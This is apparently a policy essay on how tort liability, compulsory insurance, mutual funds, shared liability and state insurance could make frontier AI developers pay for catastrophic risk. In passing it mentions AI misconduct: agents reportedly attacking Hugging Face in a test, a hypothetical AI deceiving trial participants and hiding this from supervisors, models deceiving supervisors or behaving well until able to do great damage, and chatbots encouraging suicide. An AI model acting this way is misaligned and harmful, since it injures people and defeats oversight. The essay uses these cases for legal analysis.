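Negligence law already applies to frontier developers because everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024).

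All three rules require proof that the developer's model contributed to the harm. The family may never find out whether the criminals used a model, or which one. A developer that sells access to its model has records that could show this, but nobody keeps such records for copies of an open-weight model.

The developer can also argue that the criminals, not the company, caused the death. American courts increasingly ask whether the crime was foreseeable, and a company that has published warnings about hackers misusing its model would struggle to deny that it was. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from such claims even when the misuse was foreseeable, and they could do the same for AI developers.

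Strict liability makes a defendant pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a neighbour who has to pay when their pet tiger bites off your hand, however good the cage was. Courts apply the same rule to blasting with dynamite. They could extend it to frontier AI, which only a few companies develop and which may stay dangerous even when handled carefully. But courts are reluctant to add new activities, and they usually apply the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. The argument that developing frontier AI is unusual will also weaken as more companies do it.

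Product liability mixes strict liability with rules closer to negligence, and the mix varies by state. It generally covers things that a company sells or distributes, so it would probably not have helped Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked during an internal test. Negligence law can apply even when a company has not sold or distributed the system that caused the harm.

Negligence law in the United States has a different gap, which is that it protects people against injury and property damage but seldom against purely financial or emotional harm. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives the example of a badly tested AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, who has no negligence claim against the developer under existing doctrine. The gap could matter a great deal in a catastrophe, since an attack that stopped a country's payment systems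 for a week might cause mostly financial loss. Ramakrishnan wants courts to close the gap by borrowing from criminal law and the law on deliberate wrongs. Developers would then have a duty to take care not to release agents that do things, such as fraud, that would be crimes if a person did them.

### When nobody knows how to make the model safe

To prove negligence, a victim normally names a precaution that the defendant should have taken. Nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable model reliably safe, so the victim may have no precaution to name. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that negligence law would therefore only make developers adopt well-established safety practices, while strict liability would also push them to look for better ones.

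According to Ramakrishnan, Weil goes further in more recent work and argues that courts judging negligence consider how carefully a company does something, but not whether it should do it at all. For example, a lorry driver who takes a longer route because it is prettier puts more pedestrians at risk, but hardly any court would call the choice of route negligent.

Ramakrishnan thinks this is wrong about AI. Society accepts scenic drives, but it doesn't similarly tolerate releasing a machine that may behave dangerously in ways its maker can't predict. Courts have also found the decision to go ahead negligent in itself. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 British case about a cricket ball that hit a passer-by, one judge said that nobody should play cricket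 on a ground where it can't be played without substantial risk. In the AI cases that Ramakrishnan found, every developer had said that it took reasonable care, and none had argued that its model's misbehaviour was impossible to prevent.

Ramakrishnan probably has the stronger legal argument, but a family would still have to persuade a jury that releasing the model was unreasonable even though several respectable companies had released similar ones. The family would need expert witnesses, but many independent experts have worked for the leading developers, own shares in them or depend on them for access to models.

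He therefore proposes a rule for obvious malfunctions. If a model encourages a user to commit suicide, for example, the jury could infer carelessness from that alone. Under a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. The rule would help the hospital patient's family less than it would help victims of an obvious malfunction, because a model that answers a criminal's cleverly disguised question may be working much as its developer intended.

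### When the harm exceeds what the company can pay

Even a perfect rule about fault leaves a problem with money. Suppose that releasing a model creates a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is

0.1% × $1 trillion = $1 billion

But if the developer can pay at most $50 billion, the damages it can expect to pay are only

0.1% × $50 billion = $50 million

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it can't pay the full damages a court could award. Suppose an AI company could pay only 5% of the damages from a catastrophe it caused. A safeguard that halved the chance of the catastrophe might be worth $500 million to society but would save the company only $25 million in expected damages. If the safeguard cost $200 million, liability alone would not give the company enough reason to buy it.

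Liability may even make a company more reckless after it has caused a disaster that could ruin it. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer with little left to lose may race faster while the lawsuits are pending, hoping to earn enough to survive.

He also argues that negligence handles potential bankruptcy better than strict liability. In his example, a company worth $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety programmes. The table shows each programme's cost plus the expected damages.

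| Safety programme | Its cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus damages the company expects to pay under strict liability | Cost plus full expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

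Under strict liability, the company chooses the basic programme because that costs it the least. Under negligence, a company that took reasonable care owes nothing, so if the company expects a court to accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, it will pay $50 million for that programme to avoid liability.

In the same example, this advantage disappears if the court would accept only the comprehensive programme. The company would then have to spend $200 million to avoid an expected bill of $60 million, so it would choose the basic programme and accept the risk of liability. Negligence law helps here only when reasonable care costs fairly little compared with what the company stands to lose.

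The company's wealth also changes the result. If it could pay $50 billion instead of $5 billion, the comprehensive programme would be its cheapest choice even under strict liability, with a total cost of $250 million. The largest developers may therefore have good reason to prevent a $200 billion disaster, but less reason to prevent one ten times as large.

### Charging for the disaster that didn't happen

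Weil proposes making AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Developers would be strictly liable for a class of harms from advanced AI. If a smaller harm revealed that the same model could have caused a catastrophe too large for anyone to compensate, the court would also award punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim's loss.

In the simplest version, the court divides the expected uninsurable harm among the smaller cases that the model was likely to cause. If that harm is $1 billion and the developer should have expected 20 such cases, each adds

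$1 billion ÷ 20 = $50 million

to what the company owes. Over all 20 cases, the company expects to pay the full $1 billion. The $200 million safeguard that halved the risk would now save it $500 million in punitive damages, so the company would buy it.

Weil illustrates the idea with an AI system that runs a trial of a risky new drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that using the system also created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages.

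The full formula, which he sets out in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives the punitive damages in one case as

*N* × (*C*<sub>P</sub> / *C*<sub>T</sub>) × (*E*<sub>P</sub> / *E*<sub>A</sub>)

*N* is the expected uninsurable harm, *C*<sub>P</sub> is this victim's compensation, and *C*<sub>T</sub> is all the harm the company could expect to cause and be able to pay for. A victim whose compensation is a twentieth of *C*<sub>T</sub> therefore starts with a twentieth of *N*.

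The last fraction adjusts for how closely the victim's injury is connected to the catastrophe. *E*<sub>P</sub> is an elasticity, which measures how far precautions against the injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the injury also halve that risk, the elasticity is 1. If they lower it by only 10%, the elasticity is 0.2. *E*<sub>A</sub> is the average elasticity over all the compensable harms.

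Suppose 10 of the 20 cases involve models deceiving their supervisors, with an elasticity of 1, and the other 10 involve ordinary mistakes, with an elasticity of 0.2. If the victims' losses are equal, the average elasticity is 0.6. Each deception case then adds $50 million × 1/0.6, or about $83 million, and each mistake adds $50 million × 0.2/0.6, or about $17 million. The total is still $1 billion, but the company gains far more by preventing deception than by preventing ordinary mistakes.

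Existing American law doesn't allow this. Courts normally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and they are reluctant to award a large multiple of the victim's loss. In the drug trial, the multiple is 200. Weil thinks state courts can change these rules, but he prefers legislation because developers need to know the rules before they decide what to build. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he also considers compulsory insurance and putting some of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund.

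### Whether a jury could estimate the risk

One objection is that nobody can say whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.01% or 1%. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a 0.01% chance adds $5 million to the damages in each of 20 cases, while a 1% chance adds $500 million.

Weil replies that any policy for reducing the risk depends on some estimate of its size, even an unstated one. A jury would also know more than a regulator writing rules in advance, because it would have seen how the system failed. He suggests that evaluators list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate whether the model was capable of it, how likely the model was to do it if capable, and how much harm would follow. The sum would be a minimum estimate of the risk, since the list may be incomplete.

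The jury would have to decide what probability of harm a reasonable developer would have estimated when it trained or released the model. The jury could use the failure to decide which dangers to examine, but it couldn't raise the probability just because the failure happened.

The reply is only partly convincing. A regulator can require a cheap safeguard after concluding that the risk is between serious and enormous, but a jury has to set a specific sum, and two juries could set very different ones. A legislature could narrow the range by publishing standard values for particular kinds of failure. Awards would then match the risk less closely, but companies could predict them.

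### Fewer warnings, or none

A company might also work hard to prevent the small incidents that lead to lawsuits while doing little about the catastrophe. The formula is meant to discourage this. If the company cuts the expected number of smaller cases from 20 to 10 but leaves the larger risk unchanged, the punitive damages in each case rise from $50 million to $100 million, and the expected total stays at $1 billion. The company saves only the ordinary compensation. If the court can estimate the weighting, that helps too. But a company that eliminates every small incident pays nothing, even if the remaining risk is large.

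Some disasters may give no warning, and the remedy becomes weaker as warnings become rarer. If there were only a 1% chance of a smaller case, the court would have to award $100 billion in that case to charge the company $1 billion on average. A company that could pay only $50 billion would expect to pay $500 million. If the chance were 0.1%, it would expect to pay $50 million, a twentieth of what the court meant to charge.

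Weil accepts this limit but sees no strong reason to expect it to apply. The evidence so far supports him on misaligned agents. The Hugging Face attack caused a small harm that suggested a larger danger, and METR had documented dozens of lesser incidents before it. He may be too optimistic about biological weapons, because a terrorist group could succeed in using a model to make a pathogen without a visible failure first. A capable misaligned model might also behave well until it could do a great deal of damage.

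### Harm that passes through a rival

Even a company that pays for all the harm its own models do can make other developers more dangerous. Weil imagines that Meta publishes the weights of a model, Chinese developers learn from it and come closer to the frontier, and OpenAI responds by taking less care. If OpenAI's next model then causes a disaster, no court could plausibly make Meta pay for it.

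That is a serious limit, because liability doesn't remove the commercial prize that developers race for in Gan's model. Liability can make developers more careful as they race, but they need a common rule to coordinate their speed.

In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil writes that developers could move to countries with weaker rules, and that a foreign company with few assets where the harm occurs may ignore a judgment. Governments are often immune from lawsuits, and officials respond more to political pressure than to the prospect of paying damages.

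### Should a careful developer pay?

Strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm it causes without rewarding it for all the good it does. Suppose a chatbot's answers about safe doses of a common medicine are each worth $1 to the average user and earn the developer one cent. A few people misuse the answers, so each one causes ten cents of harm on average. The public is better off with the answers, but a developer liable for every misuse would lose nine cents on each, so it would make the chatbot refuse to give them. Under a negligence rule, the developer could keep providing them as long as it took reasonable care.

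Weil proposes subsidising the beneficial work directly. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy would not affect whether a developer lets its chatbot answer questions about medicine, because the developer would receive the money either way. To change that decision, the government would have to pay for each useful kind of answer separately, which is hardly practical.

This is a good argument against strict liability for everything a model does. It is weaker against strict liability limited to catastrophic abilities, such as helping to design a new pathogen, where refusing to help most members of the public does little harm. Ramakrishnan replies that such a limit is hard to draw, since there is no clear line between the ability to find flaws in software and the ability to attack a power grid, and defenders need both. This is a real problem for hacking but a smaller one for biological weapons.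 A legislature could start by applying strict liability to a short list of abilities and leave everything else to negligence.

Strict liability may also reward a developer for making harm hard to trace. If the developer publishes a model's weights, victims will find it harder to prove that criminals used that model. A negligence rule partly offsets this, because publishing the weights without good reason may itself be negligent.

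### Published standards and reasonable care

Courts usually look at industry practice when deciding whether a developer took reasonable care. Ignoring a widely followed safety standard is strong evidence of negligence, while following one helps the defence but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed.

In 1932, an American court held that a tugboat without a working radio receiver was not reasonably equipped, even though most tugboats had none. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) use this case in *Catastrophic Liability* to argue that voluntary AI standards, such as the risk management framework from the US government's standards agency, already have some legal force. By the same reasoning, a developer that cut its testing can't excuse itself by showing that its rivals cut theirs too.

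Courts could consider a company's safety policy even though nobody can enforce it as a contract. If the company drops a safeguard and an accident follows, the old policy is evidence that the company once considered the safeguard practical. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". Lawyers could cite this to argue that the standard of reasonable care rises with a model's capability.

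But the standards are new, and a developer can follow all of them and still release a dangerous model. The prospect of a lawsuit may also discourage a company from writing down what it knows, because a memo about a danger could either help prove that the company was careful or show that it knew of the danger and went ahead. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of good governance can greatly reduce a company's liability. That finding may not apply as well to AI developers, who mostly lack the detailed regulation that nuclear operators work under.

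Legislators could reduce developers' temptation to stay ignorant of their models' risks. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest a law that would require companies to investigate those risks and would count the investigation as evidence of care. Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer that harmed someone should pay extra damages if it had not tried to discover and disclose such incidents. After a catastrophe, directors who had not hired independent investigators would be personally liable, even if the company's bankruptcy might otherwise have protected them.

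### Who in the supply chain should pay

Often one company trains a model and another puts it to use. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each business over the fee. The businesses can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. In the main version, only the businesses pay for accidents.

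Competition leads the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each wants lower costs than its rivals. The provider may spend too little, since its safety work helps every customer but it recovers only part of that benefit through fees.

In Tsoy's model, making the provider share the liability raises its fee but doesn't change safety spending. If a travel agency expects $3 million of accident costs and the law moves $2 million of them to the provider, the provider charges the agency $2 million more.

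If the law instead adds liability that neither company bore before, safety spending can rise or fall. Both companies gain more by preventing accidents, but they also have less reason to invest in the business because it is less profitable. Safety spending rises if safety work can prevent most of the new costs.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk, and the finding about sharing liability depends on both companies being able to pay. Suppose a start-up worth $10 million uses a frontier model and causes $1 billion of harm. If only the start-up is liable, victims recover at most 1% of their losses, and the model's provider has little reason to prevent the accident. Moving the liability to the provider would give it a stronger reason to do so, as well as changing the fee. For very large harms, the law should put liability on a company that can both reduce the risk and pay a substantial part of the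 damages, which will usually be the frontier developer.

*Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (Logue, 2026) suggests a similar test for when a business should pay for harm regardless of fault. The answer depends on what kind of risk remains after the business has taken care, who can reduce it and who can insure it. An AI financial adviser fails the test because it can't prevent a market crash, and no insurer can spread a loss that hits all its customers at once. A frontier developer can do a lot to reduce the risk of its model helping terrorists, but it is much less certain that anyone can insure that risk.

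### A centrepiece or a gap-filler

Weil wants liability at the centre of AI policy, with other measures filling the gaps, while van der Merwe and colleagues would give liability the secondary role. They would probably choose regulation over liability if they had to pick one, but until regulation exists, liability can discourage the worst carelessness and compensate some victims.

They also see reasons to keep liability once regulation is in place. A court can judge a new danger on its facts without waiting for a regulator to update the rules, and companies find it harder to lobby many courts than one agency. Breaking a safety rule also becomes more expensive if victims can use the breach to prove negligence.

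But liability works slowly, because a case can take years and most cases settle before a court decides the legal question. Liability may also favour overconfident companies, since the developer that most underestimates its model's danger will worry least about being sued. Regulation can require the same tests of every company, whatever its executives believe.

In September 2024, Ramakrishnan argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now writes that they are emerging and that regulation before harm occurs is urgently needed. This change fits the judgment-proof calculation, in which liability deters a company less as the possible harm outgrows what it could pay. Liability can largely address ordinary accidents, but for catastrophes it should support compulsory safeguards.

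### European law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault. The law blog Inside Privacy explains that the directive covers AI and other software. Victims can claim for psychological harm as well as property damage. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* adds that companies must disclose more evidence and that courts can presume some of the facts a victim would otherwise have to prove. A company can't use a contract to exclude its liability, and failing to supply security updates can make a product defective.

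Older products stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial update may bring them under the new ones. Frontier developers update their models so often that older models may not stay exempt for long.

The directive is less suited to catastrophes than to individual injuries. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company whose network an AI agent destroyed would have to rely on other law. A manufacturer can also generally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can restrict this defence. The defence may matter when nobody fully understands how a model works.

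A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for victims to prove claims based on fault. The European Commission abandoned it in early 2025, so national law still governs those claims.

### American bills and court cases

American legislators have concentrated on chatbots that harm their users. California has enacted a law that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system acted on its own, and another that lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would let victims sue AI developers under rules based on product liability. None of these measures would make a company pay for a catastrophe that it risked but didn't cause.

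Other proposals would protect developers from some liability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers who choose to apply. Certified developers would get a safe harbour that protects them from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models.

A safe harbour specifies what a company must do to avoid liability, which could give it more reason to take precautions against harm it could never pay for. But a certified company has less reason to do more than the certificate requires. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that this protection would lock in safety practices that are still immature. A legislature that creates a safe harbour should make the certificates expire quickly, so that the requirements can rise with the models' capability.

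The leading court cases also concern chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over her teenage son's suicide. In 2025, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case, and in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle it and four similar cases. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch the underlying model a day before a Google release. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly and took reasonable steps. Another lawsuit concerns a man who killed his mother after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusion that she was plotting against him.

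The harms in these claims are far smaller than a catastrophe, but the claims raise questions that would matter after one, such as whether a model is a product and whether competition led a company to cut its testing. The parties agreed to settle *Garcia* and the four similar cases before a final judgment on either question.

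## Insurance and shared funds for harm larger than a company can pay

A court can order a developer to pay for a disaster, but victims get little if the company runs out of money first. An insurer can pay them even if the developer is bankrupt. The insurer also charges a premium in advance, so a dangerous model costs its developer money before anything goes wrong. It can also inspect the company and refuse coverage until the company adds safeguards.

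Insurance already promotes safety in other industries. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, points out that American building owners follow fire codes mainly because they can't get fire insurance otherwise. But insurance can also make people careless, since somebody else pays for part of their mistakes. Insurers call this moral hazard and limit it by making the customer pay part of each loss.

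### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers cannot easily set a sensible price for frontier AI risk because there are few records of past losses, many customers could lose money at once, and the worst case is hard to cap.

Insurers set prices from records of past losses, but the records for AI are short and go out of date quickly. AI-related losses so far range from C$812, which a chatbot's false answer cost Air Canada, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, so an insurer can hardly say what a typical loss is. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) notes that claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, and reports that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, agents can handle tasks eight times as long by the time an insurer has a year's claims. Insurers could set prices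 from tests of current models instead, but they can't test a model that its developer shows only to selected partners.

Many businesses may also suffer losses at the same time, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business uses. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 a year. Charging each business $13,000 would raise $130 million, enough to cover the losses in almost any year. If all the businesses use the same model and fail together, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion and otherwise owes nothing. The expected loss is the same, but a year's premiums would cover only 1.3% of the $10 billion.

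Nobody can set a useful upper limit on worst-case losses. Trout and colleagues cite more than $10 trillion in direct health losses from COVID-19 in the United States alone, and an engineered pathogen could be worse.

In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, tested generative AI against nine standard criteria that insurers use. By Allen's account, it failed three, raised serious difficulties on five and passed one. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) notes that criteria of this kind date from 1982 and that people have since applied them to terrorism and pandemics, two risks for which governments have often had to step in.

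### What insurers sell now

Most insurers are withdrawing cover for AI. A standard clause that excludes generative AI from general liability policies became available in January 2026. More than 60 American insurance groups have applied to use exclusions like it, and state officials have approved over 80% of the requests. One insurer's wording excludes any claim involving "actual or alleged" use of AI, so a business could lose cover merely because a plaintiff mentioned AI. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions were still spreading and that most businesses hadn't checked their policies.

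Older insurance policies often neither include nor exclude AI. Trout and colleagues think that most of the risk from AI agents falls under these policies and that insurers have never charged for it. If a catastrophe reveals this uncharged risk, insurers may all stop covering AI at once, as they did with terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Builders and airlines then couldn't meet their lenders' insurance requirements, and construction projects and flights stopped.

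A few specialists sell AI cover, usually up to $25 million or $50 million per customer. One of them, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, requires customers to meet a safety standard and pass outside tests every three months. Trout and colleagues believe insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030 if they share data and standards, though Trout works for that company. Allen also cites two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who think fears that AI risks can't be insured are exaggerated and expect a market to develop as it did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about businesses that use AI for ordinary work, but a catastrophe at a frontier developer is much harder to insure.

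OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in October 2025. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up their own insurance subsidiaries. Such a subsidiary sets money aside, but the money is still the developer's own unless the subsidiary buys cover from other insurers.

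A $300 million insurance policy hardly changes what victims could recover from a company as rich as Anthropic, whose funds Mowshowitz puts at $131 billion in October, more than 400 times as much. Such a small policy also gives the insurer little reason to study the worst disasters, because it would lose no more in a $1 trillion catastrophe than in a $300 million accident.

### How nuclear power shares the cost

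The main precedent for a larger scheme is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers American nuclear power. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the current figures. Each plant site must have $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs the public more than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors contribute equally, up to $158 million per reactor. The money available is therefore

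$500 million + 95 × $158 million = about $15.5 billion

A 5% surcharge can raise the total to about $16.3 billion, and the industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress would have to approve any extra payment, and the act doesn't specify where the money would come from, although some accounts describe the government as a further layer of insurance.

The scheme paid quickly after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. Payments for the accident totaled about $71 million, the most the scheme has paid for any accident, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator. After a larger accident, collecting the full $158 million per reactor for the shared layer would take more than six years, because owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year.

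Critics call the cap on nuclear plant owners' liability a subsidy, because owners don't pay for the worst harm they could cause. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan cost the public more than $90 billion. For a similar accident at three American reactors, the cap would be $47.8 billion, leaving victims or taxpayers to cover more than $42 billion. Supporters reply that the system gives victims an assured source of money and has cost taxpayers little. Both points are true, but the United States has gone decades without a very large accident, so we can't tell from its record whether the cap is high enough.

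Allen warns against copying the scheme for AI. Reactors are in known places under one regulator, while a fault in one AI model could appear in thousands of businesses at once, so a law would have to define carefully what counts as a single accident. If five developers shared the cost, each would have to contribute $3 billion to match the nuclear industry's shared layer. The richest could afford far more, so a legislature that copied the nuclear cap would set it much too low.

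### Four ways to find the money

| Design | Who pays | What it rewards | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory cover | Each developer, through premiums | Safeguards that the insurer can check | Choose the least demanding insurer |
| Mutual fund | All members, through contributions | Shared safety research | Vote for lax standards |
| Shared residual liability | The responsible developer, then its competitors | Watching rivals and making them safer | Keep few assets in the company that takes the risk |
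| State insurer | Developers, through fees, and taxpayers for any shortfall | A lower estimated risk | Influence the estimates |

### Compulsory cover that rises with capability

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. A law could tie the required cover to the abilities a model shows in tests. For example, it might require $1 billion of cover for an ordinary frontier model and $20 billion for one that can break into well-defended networks without help. If the insurer saw a 1% chance each year of having to pay the full $20 billion, it would charge at least $200 million a year. A safeguard that halved that chance would immediately save the developer $100 million a year in premiums.

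Nobody currently sells $20 billion of cover for this risk, so a law requiring it would amount to a ban, and a legislature that wants a ban should say so openly. Requiring only the cover that insurers offer would barely affect the largest developers. A legislature could avoid both problems by letting a developer put its own money in a trust that only victims can draw on. The developer would then have $20 billion less to spend on chips, which would give it a strong incentive to limit its model's dangerous abilities, or to hide them if the regulator doesn't arrange the tests itself.

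Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, expects insurers to act partly as regulators when most of the risk comes from rare disasters, but not to replace regulation. But a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, cited by Allen, found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. They may also have helped finance criminals by paying ransoms. Legal minimum standards would stop insurers from competing for customers by asking fewer questions.

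### A mutual fund among developers

A mutual is an insurer owned by its customers. American nuclear operators have one, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures damage to their plants. Trout and colleagues suggest that frontier developers form a mutual to insure each other against catastrophes. Members know the technology better than an ordinary insurer does, and they all gain when one of them finds a better safeguard, because fewer disasters mean lower contributions. That gives them a reason to pay for safety research that no company would fund alone.

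The members also write the mutual's rules, so they might be lenient with one another or set standards that a new competitor can't afford to meet. A developer may not want its rivals to see its test results, so the mutual would need independent inspectors who keep the results secret. The most careless developer may not join unless the law makes membership a condition of training frontier models.

Raising enough money is a harder problem. If five members each paid the mutual $2 billion a year for five years, it would have $50 billion, enough to cover only a quarter of a $200 billion disaster. The mutual could raise more by selling catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but lose their money if a disaster happens. These bonds are expensive because investors have to put up the full amount in advance, and they supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

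### Making competitors pay the rest

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when a developer can't pay the full cost of a catastrophe, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. American insurers already do something similar for the customers of an insurer that goes bankrupt.

Suppose four developers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the market. The smallest, D, releases a model with a 1% chance a year of causing a $200 billion disaster. D is worth only $20 billion, so its competitors would owe the other $180 billion, split in proportion to their market shares.

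| Developer | Market share | Payment after the disaster | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $80 billion | $800 million |
| B | 30% | $60 billion | $600 million |
| C | 20% | $40 billion | $400 million |
| D | 10% | $20 billion | $200 million |

A safeguard costing $300 million a year would halve the chance of disaster. D would save only $100 million in expected damages, so it wouldn't buy the safeguard. Under ordinary liability, nobody else would have a reason to buy it either. Under the shared rule, D's release costs A $800 million a year, and the safeguard would save A $400 million of that. A would therefore gain even if it paid for the safeguard alone, and it has a strong reason to find out what D is doing.

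If the safeguard cost $600 million, none of the three competitors would buy it alone, even though it would save them $900 million in total. They would have to agree on how to split the cost, and each might hope the others would pay. Such agreements could also raise antitrust problems, so Friedman suggests writing an exemption into the law.

Market share is easy to measure but is a poor measure of danger. Friedman would divide the bill by riskiness, using a formula based on factors such as compute and revenue. If A's risk weighting were half its market share and the other developers' weightings equaled theirs, A's bill would fall from $80 billion to about $51 billion. A formula based only on compute and revenue wouldn't reward A for better safeguards, though, so it should also include test results.

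The rule gives competitors a motive to restrain D but no power to do so. D could refuse them access, or delay buying safeguards in the hope that they will pay for them. Its owners could also take out profits so that less is left after a disaster. If D kept only $5 billion, its competitors would owe another $15 billion. A legislature could respond by requiring a minimum amount of capital and treating a parent company and its subsidiaries as one company. It should also expect all four developers to help D fight the victims' lawsuit, since they would share the bill if D lost.

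To address moral hazard, Friedman would make competitors pay only after the responsible company has used up its own money. He points out that a developer can already leave the losses it can't afford to the public, and that competitors are better placed than the public to object. But he worries about bankrupting a company that was close to a safety breakthrough. Having competitors start paying before the company runs out of money, with the company repaying them over time, would avoid that.

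Harm can exceed what even the whole industry is able to pay. If D caused $2 trillion of harm, A alone would owe $880 billion. Like ordinary liability, the rule also doesn't remove the reward for winning the AI race and may not reach foreign developers.

### The state as insurer of last resort

Governments usually end up paying for very large disasters, whether or not they promised to. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that they should charge AI developers for this in advance. Any developer training a model above a compute threshold would have to join a government scheme and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would match the expected cost of a catastrophe, including the part the developer could never pay in damages.

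Unlike Weil's punitive damages, the fee can work without a smaller accident first revealing the danger. Trout also thinks that a developer facing unpredictable damages may prefer to spend money on lawyers, whereas a developer charged a known fee can see which risks to reduce.

A government agency would estimate the cost of each kind of disaster, and experts, including the developers' own, would estimate its probability in regular surveys. To encourage honest answers, Trout would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts how the others will answer, and an answer earns more if it is more common than the group predicted. For example, if the group predicted that 15% of the experts would put the risk above 1%, and 30% did, those 30% would earn a bonus. In theory, experts who expect the others to answer honestly do best by answering honestly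 too.

Developers would still want to report low risks, so Trout would ignore a company's own answers when setting its fee and make sure most of the experts were independent. He would also fine companies for colluding and reward people who exposed it. These precautions may not be enough when so many experts have worked for the developers. Trout acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing. The method rewards experts for predicting one another well, which can't supply knowledge that none of them has.

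The fee would have to reflect each developer's safeguards as well as its compute. Trout criticises the nuclear scheme's government fees because they depended on a plant's maximum power, so an operator couldn't lower them by running the plant more carefully.

He would spend some of the fees on safety research, using a matching formula that favours projects several developers want. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project gets (4 × 1,000)<sup>2</sup> = $16 million, of which the government adds $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million, the project gets $4 million and the government adds nothing. A developer could cheat by splitting its contribution among companies it secretly controls.

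*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) objects that under state-backed compensation generally, the public takes the losses while companies keep the profits. The same objection applies to state insurance. Trout and colleagues similarly call the American terrorism insurance scheme a straight subsidy, citing evidence that it encouraged risk-taking. The objection is strong if the state's guarantee is free, but weaker if developers pay high enough fees for it. Companies will lobby to lower those fees, and a government that wants to lead in AI may agree.

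A legislature can combine these designs so that the developer pays first, then its competitors, and then the state. Money in trust and shared liability are the better place to start, because neither requires knowing the probability of a catastrophe. The legislature can add the fee as estimates of that probability improve. The fee would be worth charging even for a disaster too large for any government to compensate the victims, because the developer would still pay for taking the risk.

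## Agreeing with competitors on safety and speed

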